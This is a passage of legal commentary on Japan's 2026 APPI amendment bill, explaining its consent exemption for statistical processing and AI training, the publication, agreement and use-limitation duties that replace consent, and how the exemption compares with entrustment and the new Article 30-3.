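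Many respondents liked the proposal but could not tell which kinds of AI it covered. Some wanted the PPC to treat AI in general, including generative AI, as equivalent to producing statistics, and to name any exceptions. Others asked whether it covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or learning from what users type into a chatbot. One gave an example that should clearly fall outside the exemption: a company could collect personal data for a system that looks up stored documents before it answers, and so end up with a searchable customer list. The PPC repeated its footnote on AI unchanged. It also limited the exemption to what its rules allow, rejecting the idea that AI development should qualify by default.

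One respondent said it may be impossible to remove all personal information from a trained model. If any trace disqualified a model from the exemption, the respondent argued, developers would have to anonymise the data first, and the model would learn less. The respondent preferred to let developers train on the data and then prevent the model from outputting personal information. Another respondent, who broadly supported the exemption, worried that generative AI might answer questions about people's private lives, and wanted a careful discussion of whether the APPI should deal with that. The PPC did not address either point in the January policy.

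Companies objected to publishing the name of every partner, saying this could reveal a project while it was still a trial and attract bad press even when nobody was at risk. They asked for broader descriptions, and for a provider's acceptance of the recipient's standard terms to count as a written agreement. Other respondents proposed adding privacy impact assessments, notice to individuals, a chance to opt out, records of each transfer and a duty to delete the data once the statistics were finished. The PPC kept the requirements for publication and a written agreement, and left the details to the Commission rules. Its January plans included none of the proposed additions, although people at the 2024 hearings had considered an impact assessment essential.

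One respondent argued that a ban on misuse does little if anyone can receive the data, including people who never intended to obey the ban. This respondent wanted independent certification of recipients, and another wanted the government to license or register them. The PPC proposed neither. Several respondents argued that if the consent requirement was removed, fines and group lawsuits had to be introduced at the same time. The PPC proposed a fine but postponed group lawsuits. A fine can deter a company that expects to be caught, but it is imposed after the misuse, so it only partly answers the objection about dishonest recipients.

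Some respondents argued that even harmless uses need consent. They wrote that personal information matters to the person it describes and that nobody should use it without that person's knowledge. Some called the plan premature, saying that there had been too little discussion and that the government first had to make sure individuals' rights would be protected. Another comment said that without detailed examples, nobody could judge whether the risk was really low.

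A more elaborate version of this argument, which seems similar to the bar federation's, is based on a right to control information about oneself. It calls for a general clause, modelled on the GDPR, that would allow use without consent when the need for the data outweighs the loss of control. The clause could permit uses unrelated to statistics, but someone would have to weigh the interests each time. The PPC kept to listed categories, which are easier for companies to apply but don't reflect how strongly a particular group of people might object.

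One respondent wanted to separate generative AI from other AI that processes data, and to replace the focus on re-identification with a ban on using the data for measures or decisions about individuals. On this view, an insurer that uses the data to refuse someone a policy does more damage than an analyst who recognises a neighbour in it. The PPC kept its broader ban on any use other than producing statistics. According to the slides, selling the records as they are or using them to target advertising for a client would breach that ban.

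**Medical records.** The strongest opposition came in a passage about medicine, presumably from a health professions' association. The critics wrote that doctors handle records strictly even when treating the patient, yet the plan could let named records go to other companies without the patient's consent. They asked who would check that the results no longer corresponded to individuals, and who would be responsible if they still did. They considered it extremely dangerous to rely on publication alone when some of the companies involved might know little about privacy or security. The PPC did not exclude medical records from the January policy or name anyone to check the results.

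One respondent opposed extending the exemption to public bodies because the law compels people to give them information. Other respondents supported the extension, and the PPC kept it.

Another respondent asked how the exemption would work when a developer trains on foreign cloud servers or has no office in Japan, since Article 28 requires separate consent for transfers overseas. The PPC did not settle this in the January policy. Itakura told his seminar in February 2026 that it was still unclear whether a company using the exemption could send data abroad without consent.

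## The April 2026 bill: which uses of personal data no longer need consent

The cabinet approved the amendment bill on 7 April 2026 and submitted it to the Diet the same day. Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary for businesses lists new exceptions to consent first, before the rules on children's and biometric data, the obligations on companies that process data for others, and the administrative fines. *Japan cabinet approves personal data-law amendment bill* (Sakamaki, 2026) describes the bill as combining stricter enforcement with looser regulation. The Diet passed the government's text, so the bill's provisions are the ones that will take effect.

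Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, considered it important for Japan's own AI models that developers could use sensitive information without consent, and said the bill sought to balance this aim with other concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*. But the exemption also allows companies overseas to receive data, on certain conditions.

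Whether a developer needs consent under the bill depends on whether its work counts as statistical processing. The bill does not single out generative AI.

### What counts as statistical processing

Article 2(13) defines statistical processing as creating information about the trends or characteristics of a large volume of information, by extracting information about its elements and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing it. The result must not be information about an individual, and Commission rules must identify the activity as unlikely to harm individuals' rights and interests.

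A project has to meet every part of this definition. Watanabe (渡邉) breaks it into five elements and gives examples for each:

| Element | Meets it | Does not meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large volume of information | Analysing what 100,000 people buy | Judging one person's creditworthiness |
| Extraction, classification, comparison or other analysis | Sorting records by age group or region | Compiling a profile of one person |
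| A finding about trends or characteristics | Patterns of disease or spending | A guess at one person's medical history |
| Nothing about an individual in the result | A statistical table, a general-purpose AI model | A score or assessment of one person |
| Low risk, as set by Commission rules | Anonymous statistical analysis | Analysis for discriminating against people, selecting them or selling to them |

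Nearly all the examples in the last column fail on the fourth element, because the result concerns one person. The first element excludes less than it seems to, because Article 2(13) gives no minimum number and refers to a large volume of information, not a large number of people. A phone that logs a man's location every minute for ten years produces more than five million entries. An analyst could find trends in them, but the analysis would not qualify because the trends would describe only that man.

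The fourth element also excludes information about an individual, a broader category than personal information because it doesn't have to identify anyone. A browsing history filed under a cookie ID, for example, names nobody but is still about an individual. A retailer therefore can't meet the definition by replacing customers' names with random numbers and giving each number a score. The government told the Diet that the result has to be more general than even anonymised information, which can still contain one row for each person.

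Totals and averages usually qualify for the exemption, but not always. A table of illnesses by village, sex and age may have a cell with only one person in it, and the neighbours will know who that is. Watanabe expects the exemption won't cover results detailed enough for readers to identify the person behind a figure.

Under the fifth element, the PPC decides which activities qualify. In a paper of 1 October 2026 on the draft rules, the PPC's secretariat described statistical processing as making AI models or statistics that no longer correspond to specific individuals, with proper safeguards such as deleting data that is no longer needed. On this approach, if two companies trained the same model on the same records but only one had adequate safeguards, only that company would be doing statistical processing.

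### Collecting sensitive information that is already public

The exemption has two parts. Article 30-2(1) covers acquiring sensitive information, but only if that information is public. Article 30-2(5) covers sharing data with a third party, whether or not the data is public.

Under Article 30-2(1), a business may acquire sensitive information without the consent that Article 20(2) normally requires, provided the information is public at the time. The business must also need it for statistical processing, or to supply it to someone else for that purpose, and must publish certain details about what it is doing.

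This exception covers information that is public when the business collects it, no matter who published it, unlike the existing exception for public information. A developer will therefore be able to collect the neighbourhood forum post about a woman's diabetes without her consent if anyone can read the forum and the developer uses the post only for statistical processing.

Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues think the exemption probably excludes pages with restricted access and pages already deleted. A developer also can't take a person's medical history from a private database just because a newspaper once printed the same facts. The developer has to get the information from the public source. A deleted post that survives in a public web archive is a harder case, because anyone can still read it even though its author tried to withdraw it.

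On the wording alone, even a stolen list of patients counts as public once someone posts it on an open website. But a developer that knowingly collected the list could be breaking the law, because Article 30-2(1) sets aside only the consent rule in Article 20(2). Article 20(1), which bans acquiring personal information by improper means, still applies.

This route can make the download lawful, which filtering the data afterwards cannot do, but developers may still have to filter. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues interpret the requirement of need to mean that a developer should not seek out sensitive information, but should filter out what it can and rely on the exemption for what gets through. They expect the PPC's 2023 requests to OpenAI to remain a practical guide, including the request to stop collecting from a particular site when the person concerned objects.

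Their interpretation suits a crawler that collects information about illnesses by accident, but it suits other projects less well. For example, a team that wants to model how people describe depression online has to look for posts about depression, and it needs them to produce the kind of general finding that the definition describes. Article 30-2(1) requires a real need for the data, but it does not obviously require the collection to be accidental.

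Filtering is also harder for pictures than for text. A photograph may show someone's disability or someone taking part in a religious ceremony, or it may have appeared with a report of an arrest, and a program that searches for words will miss all of these. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues suggest that developers of image and video models will need a different approach from the one used for text models. They leave open whether the exemption applies to data on servers abroad.

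### Sharing records that nobody has published

Article 30-2(5) lets a business give personal data to a third party without consent if the recipient needs it for statistical processing. This sharing is exempt from Article 27(1), which requires consent for sharing, and from Article 18, which limits a business to the purpose it originally stated.

A pharmacy chain could use this route to give an AI company its customers' prescriptions. A charity that helps former prisoners find work could hand over their criminal records. Neither the customers nor the former prisoners need have published anything, and nobody has to ask them. (A hospital would also have to consider its doctors' duty of confidentiality.)

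The government confirmed this in answers to the Diet, saying that local authorities, national bodies, companies and sole traders could all obtain non-public medical histories with the patients' names on them. Watanabe warns businesses not to confuse the two routes, since readers could easily assume that the word "public" in Article 30-2(1) also limits sharing.

The recipient's purposes must all be statistical. Suppose a supermarket wants to give its purchase records to an analytics firm that plans to forecast demand and choose which customers get coupons. The forecasting would qualify on its own, but because the firm also plans to choose customers for coupons, the supermarket cannot use the exemption to share the records.

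Article 31-3 creates a similar exception for personally referable information, such as cookie IDs, location data and browsing histories. An advertising platform could supply browsing histories for statistical processing without the consent check in Article 31, and the recipient would take on duties similar to those for personal data. Watanabe sees this as closing a loophole, because companies might otherwise have argued that data could circulate freely if it didn't name anyone.

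The bill lets a company use the exemption to send data abroad if the foreign recipient has a system that meets the PPC's standards. When Diet members asked about training on cloud servers overseas, the government replied that the exemption does not relax the existing rules on transfers abroad.

A company that only wants a contractor to build a model for it may not need the exemption, because it can still use entrustment, which neither side has to publish. Watanabe advises companies to check first whether entrustment is enough. The exemption is more useful when the recipient uses the data for its own purposes or combines data from several companies.

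**Linking records.** The three supermarket chains and the payment company from the earlier example will be able to give their records to an AI firm without asking their customers. It is less certain that the firm can match each household's groceries to its card payments. Watanabe's list of processing that will remain hard to justify includes linking one person's records across several services and matching individuals against the recipient's own database.

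The definition supports a more generous view because it restricts the output of the processing. A model of household spending need not describe any particular household, even if the firm had to link records to build it. The PPC also justified the exemption by citing companies' need to analyse their data together, and a ban on linking would prevent much of that analysis. But a file that joins a person's shopping, payments and prescriptions is more dangerous than any of the three files it came from. The PPC could allow linking as an intermediate step and avoid most of this danger by requiring the firm to delete the linked file afterwards.

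### Whether the provider has to remove names

The exemption imposes no general duty to remove names. The government told the Diet that it would not limit in advance which personal information a recipient could receive, and that providers would not have to process the data before sharing it. It explained that deleting names from structured data is easy, but much of the useful data is unstructured, and a uniform duty to clean it would heavily burden providers such as hospitals.

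For example, a retailer can delete the name column from its customer database in seconds. Its call-centre transcripts are harder to clean because the names appear in the middle of sentences, along with nicknames, misspellings and remarks like "my sister, the one who teaches at the primary school". Software will find most of the names but not all, and it will delete some ordinary words by mistake, since Sakura is both a woman's name and the word for cherry blossom.

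The recipient must need the data for statistical processing, which limits the use of names. According to Watanabe, the government explained that a provider breaks the law if it passes on names or similar details without thinking about it, when the planned processing plainly doesn't require them and the provider could easily delete them.

A retailer that gives a developer its purchase history for a model of umbrella sales has to delete the name column first, because the model needs dates, districts and perhaps the weather, but not customers' names. The retailer can send call-centre transcripts with some names still in them if the developer needs the transcripts and removing every name would be difficult.

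The PPC's secretariat worded the test slightly differently in October. Under its version, a provider may not share data that carries a high risk of harm if the statistical processing does not require it and deleting it is not technically difficult. This is stricter because a provider could no longer argue that deletion was possible but tedious. It is also looser because it covers only high-risk data, which surely includes a name listed with a diagnosis but may not include a name listed with an umbrella purchase.

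Some projects do need identifying details, at least for a time. To match customers across two companies' files, a developer needs something that appears in both, such as a name and date of birth. Even then, the companies could often replace these details with a code they both calculate in the same way, so the developer can match the rows without seeing the names.

Developers of language models could give two reasons for keeping real names. The stronger is that replacing every name in a large collection of free text is difficult, though developers should be able to show that they tried. The weaker is that a model that has never seen Japanese names will handle them badly. This is true, but the model could learn how names work from invented ones, and it doesn't need to learn which patient had which illness.

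The need requirement therefore protects people more when their data is in a table than when it is free text, although a doctor's notes or a recorded complaint may reveal far more about someone than a table does. The government said repeatedly that it wanted to narrow this gap through Commission rules and guidelines that steer companies towards deletion, pseudonymisation or other privacy-enhancing technologies before they share data or train on it. But it declined to make any of these a condition in the Act.

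The provider also has to judge what another company's project requires. A retailer can see that umbrella forecasts don't need names, but it may not be able to tell whether a new type of model needs exact birth dates or only ages. The PPC's secretariat considers it desirable for the provider and developer to agree on which data items are necessary and to keep a record, which would at least require the developer to give its reasons.

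### Which kinds of AI qualify

The government has confirmed that statistical processing can include AI development. Watanabe cautions that this does not cover every stage of every project. Developers have to check whether the result of each stage relates back to an individual.

A stage that falls outside the definition comes under the ordinary rules and may still be lawful. Under those rules, a company can use its own customers' data within the purpose it stated, or ask for consent.

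**Pretraining a general language model** has the clearest case for qualifying. In this first and largest stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next one. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues think pretraining is very likely to qualify, because the developer is extracting general patterns of language, grammar and knowledge about the world, and isn't trying to produce information about anyone.

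The government treats general-purpose training as meeting the definition of statistical processing, provided that the finished model no longer corresponds to specific individuals. This condition can be difficult to meet, because knowledge about the world includes facts about people, and a model may repeat some of them when a user asks. Whether developers can separate a model from the people in its training data is both a technical and a legal question.

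**Fine-tuning on one person's history** is outside the exemption. For example, a company might further train a general model on a customer's messages and purchases so that it writes in her style and recommends things she will like. The result is information about an individual because the company is training the model to reflect her in particular.

Other fine-tuning can qualify. For example, a developer might train a general model on many engineering reports to teach it the field's vocabulary and common faults, and the result would concern engineering, not the people who wrote the reports. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues make a similar distinction for training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those the raters preferred. Training on anonymous ratings of general quality may fall within the definition, but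 training a model to learn a particular user's preferences may not.

**Scoring job applicants**, or at least producing the scores, also falls outside the definition. Watanabe excludes it in principle, and the government told the Diet that scoring individuals does not meet the definition. Using the data to target advertising or sales at individuals is outside it too.

The training that comes before the scoring is harder to classify. Suppose several employers give a developer the files of 50,000 former employees, and the developer trains a model to find which CV features correlate with staying in a job for five years. These correlations are trends in a large volume of information and need not describe any of the 50,000 people. A new applicant then sends a CV to an employer, who enters it into the model to get a score. The developer could argue that the training was statistical processing and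 that only the scoring comes under the ordinary rules.

There are two good arguments against the developer. First, it built the model to score people, so it is doubtful that all its purposes were statistical. Second, selecting people is one of Watanabe's examples of a purpose that fails the low-risk element. The first argument would be much weaker if the developer only published its finding about CVs, but an employer could still read and apply the finding.

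Members of the Diet asked how the law would control the use of AI findings in hiring, lending, insurance and pricing. The government pointed to the APPI's existing ban on improper use, in Article 19, and to anti-discrimination rules in each field, rather than to the definition of statistical processing. This suggests that the definition protects people whose records go into a model better than it protects people who are later judged using that model.

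**Predicting one patient's risk** raises the same problem. A developer could train a model on 200,000 health records to learn how blood pressure, age and smoking relate to strokes. The training alone is close to ordinary medical statistics. But when a doctor enters a patient's readings and the model estimates her chance of a stroke, the estimate is information about her and can't be the product of statistical processing. The doctor would need another basis for using her data, and the clinic's stated purpose of treating her may well provide one.

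Watanabe excludes applicant scoring in principle, but says only that AI which estimates people's health risks and shows them the result needs careful consideration. The definition does not explain the difference, because both systems produce information about an individual. The most likely explanation is the risk of harm, since a stroke warning usually helps the person who receives it, while a low score may keep an applicant from getting a job. That difference would disappear if an insurer used the same stroke model to refuse customers. Until the PPC decides whether training and later use count as one activity or two, developers of predictive models can't be sure that the exemption covers them.

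**Retrieving personal records to answer a prompt** is clearly outside the exemption from consent. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a store of documents and gives the relevant ones to a language model to write its answer from. If a receptionist asks when Ms Tanaka last visited the clinic, the system has to find Ms Tanaka's record, not a trend, and the answer is useful only because it is about her. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues conclude that companies need a different legal basis for personal information in prompts and retrieval systems.

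The clinic may already have that basis, since it can use its own records to run its appointments. But it could not use the exemption to collect another clinic's records and load them into the same system. A developer that trains a model under the exemption and then keeps the training data as a searchable store would have the same problem. The training may have been lawful, but the search tool is a new use of the data, and its results are about individuals.

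### Two other exceptions to consent

The bill also widens the exceptions to consent in two situations unrelated to statistics. Both changes apply to the three main consent rules, which cover using information beyond its stated purpose, acquiring sensitive information and sharing personal data. Unlike the statistics exemption, they allow a business to use the data to do something for or about the particular person.

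The first expands the existing exceptions for protecting life, health or property, for public health and for the welfare of children. Previously, a business could rely on these only if getting the person's consent was difficult. Under the bill, it can also rely on them if it has reasonable grounds for not asking.

For example, a school may suspect a father of hurting his child. It has his telephone number, so it could hardly claim that he was difficult to reach, but asking for his consent before sharing information about him could put the child in more danger. In their clause-by-clause guide to the bill, Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues name child protection, emergency medicine and disaster response as areas where it can be wrong to make action depend on consent, even if someone could ask for it. They advise businesses to record their reasons for not asking, including how urgent the matter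 was and whether there was another way.

The second exception covers sharing where the handling of the data is clearly necessary to perform a contract with the person, or where the circumstances otherwise show that it is not against the person's wishes and does not harm their rights or interests. Commission rules will specify the cases.

A travel website has to tell the hotel who is coming when someone books a room, and a bank has to pass details to the receiving bank when someone sends money abroad. Neither customer would be surprised, and a separate request for consent would add a click but little protection. But the use must be one the person would reasonably expect, not just one the business finds convenient. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues note that a line in the small print of general terms of use would not be enough.

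This exception is unlikely to help AI developers much. A hotel guest expects the booking site to give the hotel her name and arrival date, but she has no particular reason to expect it to send her travel history to a company training a model. To share that history, the site would need her consent or would have to meet the conditions for statistical processing.

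## The duties that replace consent

A company that uses the exemption does not have to get consent, but it must follow other rules. Paragraphs 1 and 5 of Article 30-2 remove the need for consent, and most of the remaining paragraphs, up to the fourteenth, contain these rules. Watanabe (渡邉) describes the design as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit, meaning that companies can get data more easily but the law restricts what they do with it afterwards.

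Suppose a retailer that sells umbrellas holds the purchase records of 100,000 loyalty-card members, and a developer wants to use those records to train a model that forecasts sales by district. The developer plans to own the model and license it to other shops, so it is not working as the retailer's contractor.

### Before the records leave the retailer

Paragraph 5(1) requires both companies to publish a notice before the transfer. Each notice must name both companies and describe the planned statistical processing. The PPC will add required items and set the method of publication by rule, and it is still drafting the format.

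Watanabe expects the notice to be more specific than a line in a privacy policy saying that the company may pass data to service providers. The retailer might write that it supplies the dates, products and store districts of purchases by about 100,000 members to a named developer, which will train a model to forecast demand by district. If it wrote only that it uses data "to improve services with AI", readers could not tell whether the result would be about them.

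The notice is a condition of the exemption. If either company fails to publish it, the retailer has broken Article 27(1) by sharing personal data without consent, even if the forecasts are harmless.

The companies also need a written or electronic agreement. Under paragraph 5(2), it only has to state clearly that the transfer takes place under paragraph 5. The statement is useful because a company can hand over the same file under several different rules, and both sides should know which duties apply. A developer that receives the file as a contractor has different duties from one that receives it under the exemption.

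In practice the agreement will have to be longer. Watanabe recommends listing the data items and how the developer will handle and secure them, and repeating the bans on using the data for other purposes or passing it on. The law already imposes those bans on the developer, but a contract can also let the retailer inspect the developer's work and end the arrangement. The retailer needs this protection because it can face an administrative fine if it relies on the developer's word without checking. Watanabe also advises the companies to agree on the text of their notices in advance, since the notices have to match.

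These conditions do not require pseudonymised records or a privacy impact assessment. According to Watanabe's July slides on the promulgated law, the government told the Diet that even raw data with device identifiers, coordinates and times could qualify. The retailer must still remove the names if the forecasts plainly don't need them and removing them is easy. Commission rules may add safeguards for particular kinds of processing.

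Nobody has to approve the project either. When Diet members asked about personal information that might remain in trained models, the government declined to require prior review or third-party audits. It preferred guidelines, proper agreements between the companies and investigations after the fact. The PPC may therefore first learn of a project from the notice, at about the same time as everyone else.

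### While the developer holds the records

Under paragraph 6, the developer must keep its notice up for as long as it handles the records, including any copy or processed version. A developer that deletes the original file but keeps a cleaned-up version for the next round of training must still keep the notice up.

It is less clear whether the retailer must keep its own notice up. Watanabe's May 2026 newsletter says both sides must, but his July newsletter mentions only the recipient. The July version better fits paragraph 6 as he describes it, since that paragraph is addressed to the business that received the data. The retailer has a practical reason to leave its notice up anyway, because it needs one in place whenever it sends a new batch of records.

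If the developer wants to change the processing, paragraph 7 requires both companies to announce the change first. The retailer can therefore block a change by refusing to publish it. For minor details, such as a change to its company name, the developer can update the notice promptly afterwards.

The notice duty suits a fixed statistical project better than AI development, where teams often change their data and aims. Watanabe points out that the notice must keep matching what the developer of a generative model does. A developer could avoid repeated updates by describing its plans very broadly, but the public would then learn little from the notice, and it would hardly limit what the developer could do. How well the duty works will depend on how much detail the Commission rules demand.

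**Using the records.** Under paragraph 9, the developer may use the records only as needed for the published processing, with exceptions such as uses based on law. This is stricter than the ordinary rule in Article 17(2), which lets a company change its purpose on its own if the new purpose is reasonably related to the old one.

The limit applies to people as well as software. The government told the Diet that even a quick glance at the data for another purpose would break the law. An engineer at the developer may open a few records to find out why the training program keeps failing, but not to look up what her neighbour bought last week. The two actions could leave nearly identical entries in an access log, so the developer would need to record why staff opened the records as well as when.

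A proviso to paragraph 5 bars the developer from using the exemption to give the records to another company, even one that also wants to produce statistics. Paragraph 10 adds a general ban on giving third parties personal data received under the exemption. This ban applies regardless of Article 27(1), so the developer apparently could not avoid it by collecting the customers' consent later. Paragraph 11 extends the ban to information that is not personal data, so the developer can't avoid it by partly processing the file first.

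The developer can probably still hire a specialist firm to clean the records, since Watanabe notes that the rules on entrustment, business succession and joint use continue to apply in an adapted form. Renting cloud storage can be simpler. Under the PPC's existing guidance, a host counts as neither a third party nor a contractor if it is barred, both by contract and in practice, from handling the stored data.

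Paragraph 14 applies the security duties in Articles 23 to 25, which require a business to protect data and supervise its employees and contractors. Those articles ordinarily cover only personal data, so the extension is likely to matter most for material that nobody has indexed by person, such as millions of downloaded web pages.

All these limits apply to the records and versions made from them. They do not cover a finished result that no longer corresponds to any individual, because the APPI does not regulate statistical information. So the developer can license its forecasting model to the retailer's competitors, unless its contract with the retailer forbids it.

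### Three later uses that would break the law

Suppose the two companies have done everything correctly and the developer has finished the umbrella model. The developer still has the 100,000 records, and its staff suggest other ways to use them.

- The sales team wants to predict which customers are about to stop shopping at the retailer, so that the retailer can send them coupons. The result would be a score for each customer, which is information about an individual. The companies could not make this lawful under the exemption by updating their notices, because it isn't statistical processing.
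- The research team wants to train a second model on the same records, to find out how price changes affect demand. This may well be statistical processing, but the notices describe only forecasts by district. The team would break paragraph 9 if it started now. It could go ahead if both companies first announced the change and the new work met the definition.
- Another AI company offers to buy the records to train a forecasting model of its own. Selling them would break the ban on passing data on, although the buyer's purpose is the same as the developer's. The buyer would have to ask the retailer, which could share its own records again with a new agreement and new notices.

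The research team's idea raises a problem with Watanabe's guidance. He says that reusing data to train AI or improve the recipient's own services will remain hard to justify under the exemption. Read literally, this conflicts with the government's position that statistical processing can include AI development, and with his own view that general model training can qualify. It makes more sense as a warning against training that the companies have not announced. In his May newsletter, he goes further and treats a service company's use of the data for its own models as a non-statistical purpose, which would rule out much of what the exemption is for. A cautious developer would name every model it plans to train.

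### Companies that collect public pages

A company that collects public sensitive information under paragraph 1 has no provider to sign an agreement with. Before collecting the information, it publishes a notice giving its name and what it plans to do. The Act mentions the internet as a way to publish. Watanabe expects the notice to cover the data sources, the kinds of information, the processing, whether the company will supply the data to others, and a contact point.

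The company may plan to process the information itself, to supply it to others for statistical processing, or both. Paragraph 4 then limits the company to what it announced. For example, if it collected posts about illness to study how patients describe their symptoms, it can't let its marketing department search the posts for people to sell medicines to.

The rule on sharing data is looser here. Under paragraph 5, the company can give data it has collected to another business if its notice said it would. The two companies then need an agreement and their own notices, and the recipient can't use the exemption to pass the data on.

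| Duty under Article 30-2 | Provider | Recipient | Collector of public sensitive information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a notice first | Yes, naming both companies (para. 5) | Yes, naming both companies (para. 5) | Yes, naming itself (para. 1) |
| Sign an agreement citing the exemption | Yes (para. 5) | Yes (para. 5) | Only when supplying the data to someone else |
| Keep the notice up | Unclear | Yes (para. 6) | Yes (para. 2) |
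| Announce changes of substance first | Yes, when the recipient's plans change (para. 7) | Yes, together with the provider (para. 7) | Yes (para. 3) |
| Use the data only as published | No; the ordinary rules cover its own records | Yes (para. 9) | Yes (para. 4) |
| Avoid sharing it under the exemption again | No; it can share its own records with others | Yes (paras. 5, 10 and 11) | No, if its notice mentioned supply (para. 10) |
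| Keep the data secure | Yes, under the ordinary rules | Yes (para. 14) | Yes (para. 14) |

Under Article 31-3, similar duties apply to a company that receives browsing histories or other personally referable information and acquires it as personal data, for instance because it can match the information to named customers. The company must keep a notice posted, use the data only for the published purpose, keep it secure and not pass it on.

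### What the people in the data can do

Nobody has to ask the 100,000 customers for consent or notify them individually of the transfer. A customer who wants to know about it has to find the notice herself, but she knows where she shops and can check those companies' websites.

The woman whose neighbour mentioned her diabetes on a forum does not know which developers to contact. Any number of them may have copied the page, and she has probably never dealt with any of them. Even if she found a notice that listed the forum as a source, she could not tell from it whether the developer had collected that particular post.

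The minister responsible told the Diet that seeing an announcement does not by itself entitle people to demand that a provider leave their information out. 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), the office of Ryo Koriyama, warned in slides on the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party's website that the amendment could shift the system towards data circulating without the individual's involvement. The slides list the conditions as publication, a written agreement, and limits on use and onward sharing, all of which are duties on companies.

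The amendment creates new rights to stop the use of personal data, but only for certain kinds. People can generally ask a business to stop using their face-recognition data, even if it has done nothing wrong. A parent or other legal representative normally exercises a similar right for data about children under 16. A mother could presumably ask the retailer to stop sharing her 14-year-old's purchases, unless an exception applied, such as serious disruption to the business. If the developer had already trained the model, her request would come too late to keep the purchases out of it.

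An adult customer has to rely on the older rights in Article 35 of the Act. These let people demand that a business stop using or delete their data if the business has handled it unlawfully or no longer needs it, or if the handling is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests. The last of these grounds will rarely help against a company that follows the rules, because the exemption covers only activities that the PPC considers unlikely to cause harm.

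Her position is better if the companies have broken the rules. If they never published a notice, the retailer has shared her data unlawfully, and she can demand that it stop. The government gave a similar answer when Diet members asked about companies that apply another of the new consent exceptions too broadly, adding that people could ask the PPC to mediate and ultimately go to court. Her claim is less straightforward if the developer received the records lawfully and later misused them. Article 35 as it stood before the amendment lists breaches of Article 18 among the grounds for such a demand, but the developer would have broken the separate limit in Article 30-2. She might have to argue that the misuse was likely to harm her.

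In either case, the customer would first have to find out. If she knows that the retailer is sharing data, she can in principle spot a missing notice, but she cannot see what the developer's staff do with the records on its servers.

### Sending records abroad

The retailer can use the exemption for a developer in California only if the developer has a system for protecting the data that meets the PPC's standards. Under the existing rules, a foreign company can usually show this through a contract that binds it to protections in line with the APPI, or through certification under an international privacy scheme. PPC rules will set the standards for the exemption.

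After the transfer, paragraph 13 requires the retailer to take steps to make sure the developer keeps up equivalent protection, and to publish information about those steps. Article 28(3) normally requires a company to give such information to individuals who ask for it. That rule does not apply to transfers under the exemption, so the retailer must publish the information instead.

The exemption will let companies send customers' records to a foreign developer without asking the customers. Under Article 28, a company could already send data abroad without special consent if the recipient had an adequate system, so the government is correct, as far as that article goes, that the exemption does not loosen the existing rules on transfers abroad. But the company still needed consent under Article 27(1) to share data with a third party, at home or abroad, and the exemption removes that requirement.

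Some Diet members worried that a foreign state could seize data from servers on its territory, or that a company under its control could collect records in Japan, supposedly for statistics, and use them for intelligence work or to profile Japanese people. The government replied that if there is a risk that a foreign state will access the data, a company must either inform people and get their consent, or use contracts and supervision that can manage the risk. It also pointed to the duties of publication and purpose limitation, the administrative fine, and cooperation with police and foreign authorities.

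That answer works better for an ordinary company than for one controlled by a foreign government. A developer that sells to Japanese customers has contracts and a reputation to lose. But a contract can't stop a state from using its legal powers, and a company working for that state would have little reason to report a breach. The safest course for the retailer is to keep details that could identify people out of any file it sends abroad.

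### Choosing between the exemption and entrustment

The retailer could instead use entrustment and hire the developer to build a model for it, which requires no public notice.

In an entrustment, the client decides how the contractor handles the data, and the contractor only helps with the client's work. A developer that chooses what to build and keeps the model for its own business is a third party, even if the contract calls the arrangement an entrustment.

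| | Entrustment | The exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose purpose the work serves | The client's | The recipient's own, if it is statistical processing |
| Public notice | Not required | Required from both sides |
| Supervision | The client must supervise the contractor (Article 25) | The provider has no duty to supervise under Article 25 |
| Results about individuals | Possible, within the client's lawful purpose | Not allowed |
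| Records from several companies | The contractor can't match them person by person | Pooling possible; matching uncertain |
| What limits the recipient | The contract and Article 30-3 | Article 30-2 |

Watanabe says the exemption shifts the burden on companies, and doubts that it will always lighten it. The retailer no longer has to supervise the developer as it would a contractor, but it has to publish a notice and coordinate every substantive change. If dozens of retailers join a project, an industry body could write one notice and one agreement for all of them, which would keep the cost down. If each retailer negotiates its own terms, the paperwork may be heavier than under entrustment.

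Companies have another reason to choose entrustment when the data is sensitive. A pharmacy chain that lawfully holds its customers' medical histories can already give them to a contractor on the same terms as other personal data, and the amendment leaves that largely unchanged. Under the exemption, by contrast, Commission rules may require more detailed notices for sensitive data.

Entrustment is less useful for combining several clients' data. Under the PPC's published guidance, a contractor may not match the clients' records person by person. It may count each client's data separately and add up the totals, for example to show how many umbrellas three chains sold in each district, but it can't work out how many households buy umbrellas at one chain and raincoats at another.

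### Article 30-3 and contractors that train their own models

Under the old law, contractors were already supposed to handle personal data only for their clients' work. But the Act imposed the duty mainly on clients, who had to supervise their contractors, and no separate provision prohibited the contractors themselves from going further. The new Article 30-3 prohibits a contractor from handling the data beyond what it needs for the work the client gave it, with narrow exceptions such as saving lives and disaster relief.

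Watanabe gives examples of what this rules out. A contractor may not use a client's data to train a general model or a model for another client, to improve its own product, or to look for sales leads. It also may not combine several clients' records for its own analysis. He warns that a phrase like "to improve quality" in the contract will not make such uses lawful, because their lawfulness depends on whether the client's work requires them.

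The amendment also exempts contractors from some of the Act's rules under Article 58-2 if they follow detailed instructions to do purely mechanical work, such as data entry, printing or scanning. The contract must specify how the contractor handles the data, and the contractor must follow those terms in practice. An AI provider that uses its customers' prompts to improve its model is unlikely to qualify, because it decides what to learn from them.

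For example, a software company might run customer-service chatbots for 40 shops and keep the conversations. The shops hired it to answer their customers, so Article 30-3 will stop it from using the conversations to train a chatbot that it sells to everyone. It could instead ask each shop to share the conversations under Article 30-2, if the training counts as statistical processing. Each shop would then have to publish a notice naming the software company, and some may refuse because their customers and competitors could read the notice.

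The amendment has no transitional rule that treats existing entrustment contracts as compliant. Watanabe therefore advises companies to first review their long-running cloud and outsourcing contracts, checking who decides how the contractor handles the data and whether any clause lets the contractor use the data for its own purposes.

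## Fines, criminal penalties and new protections in the same law

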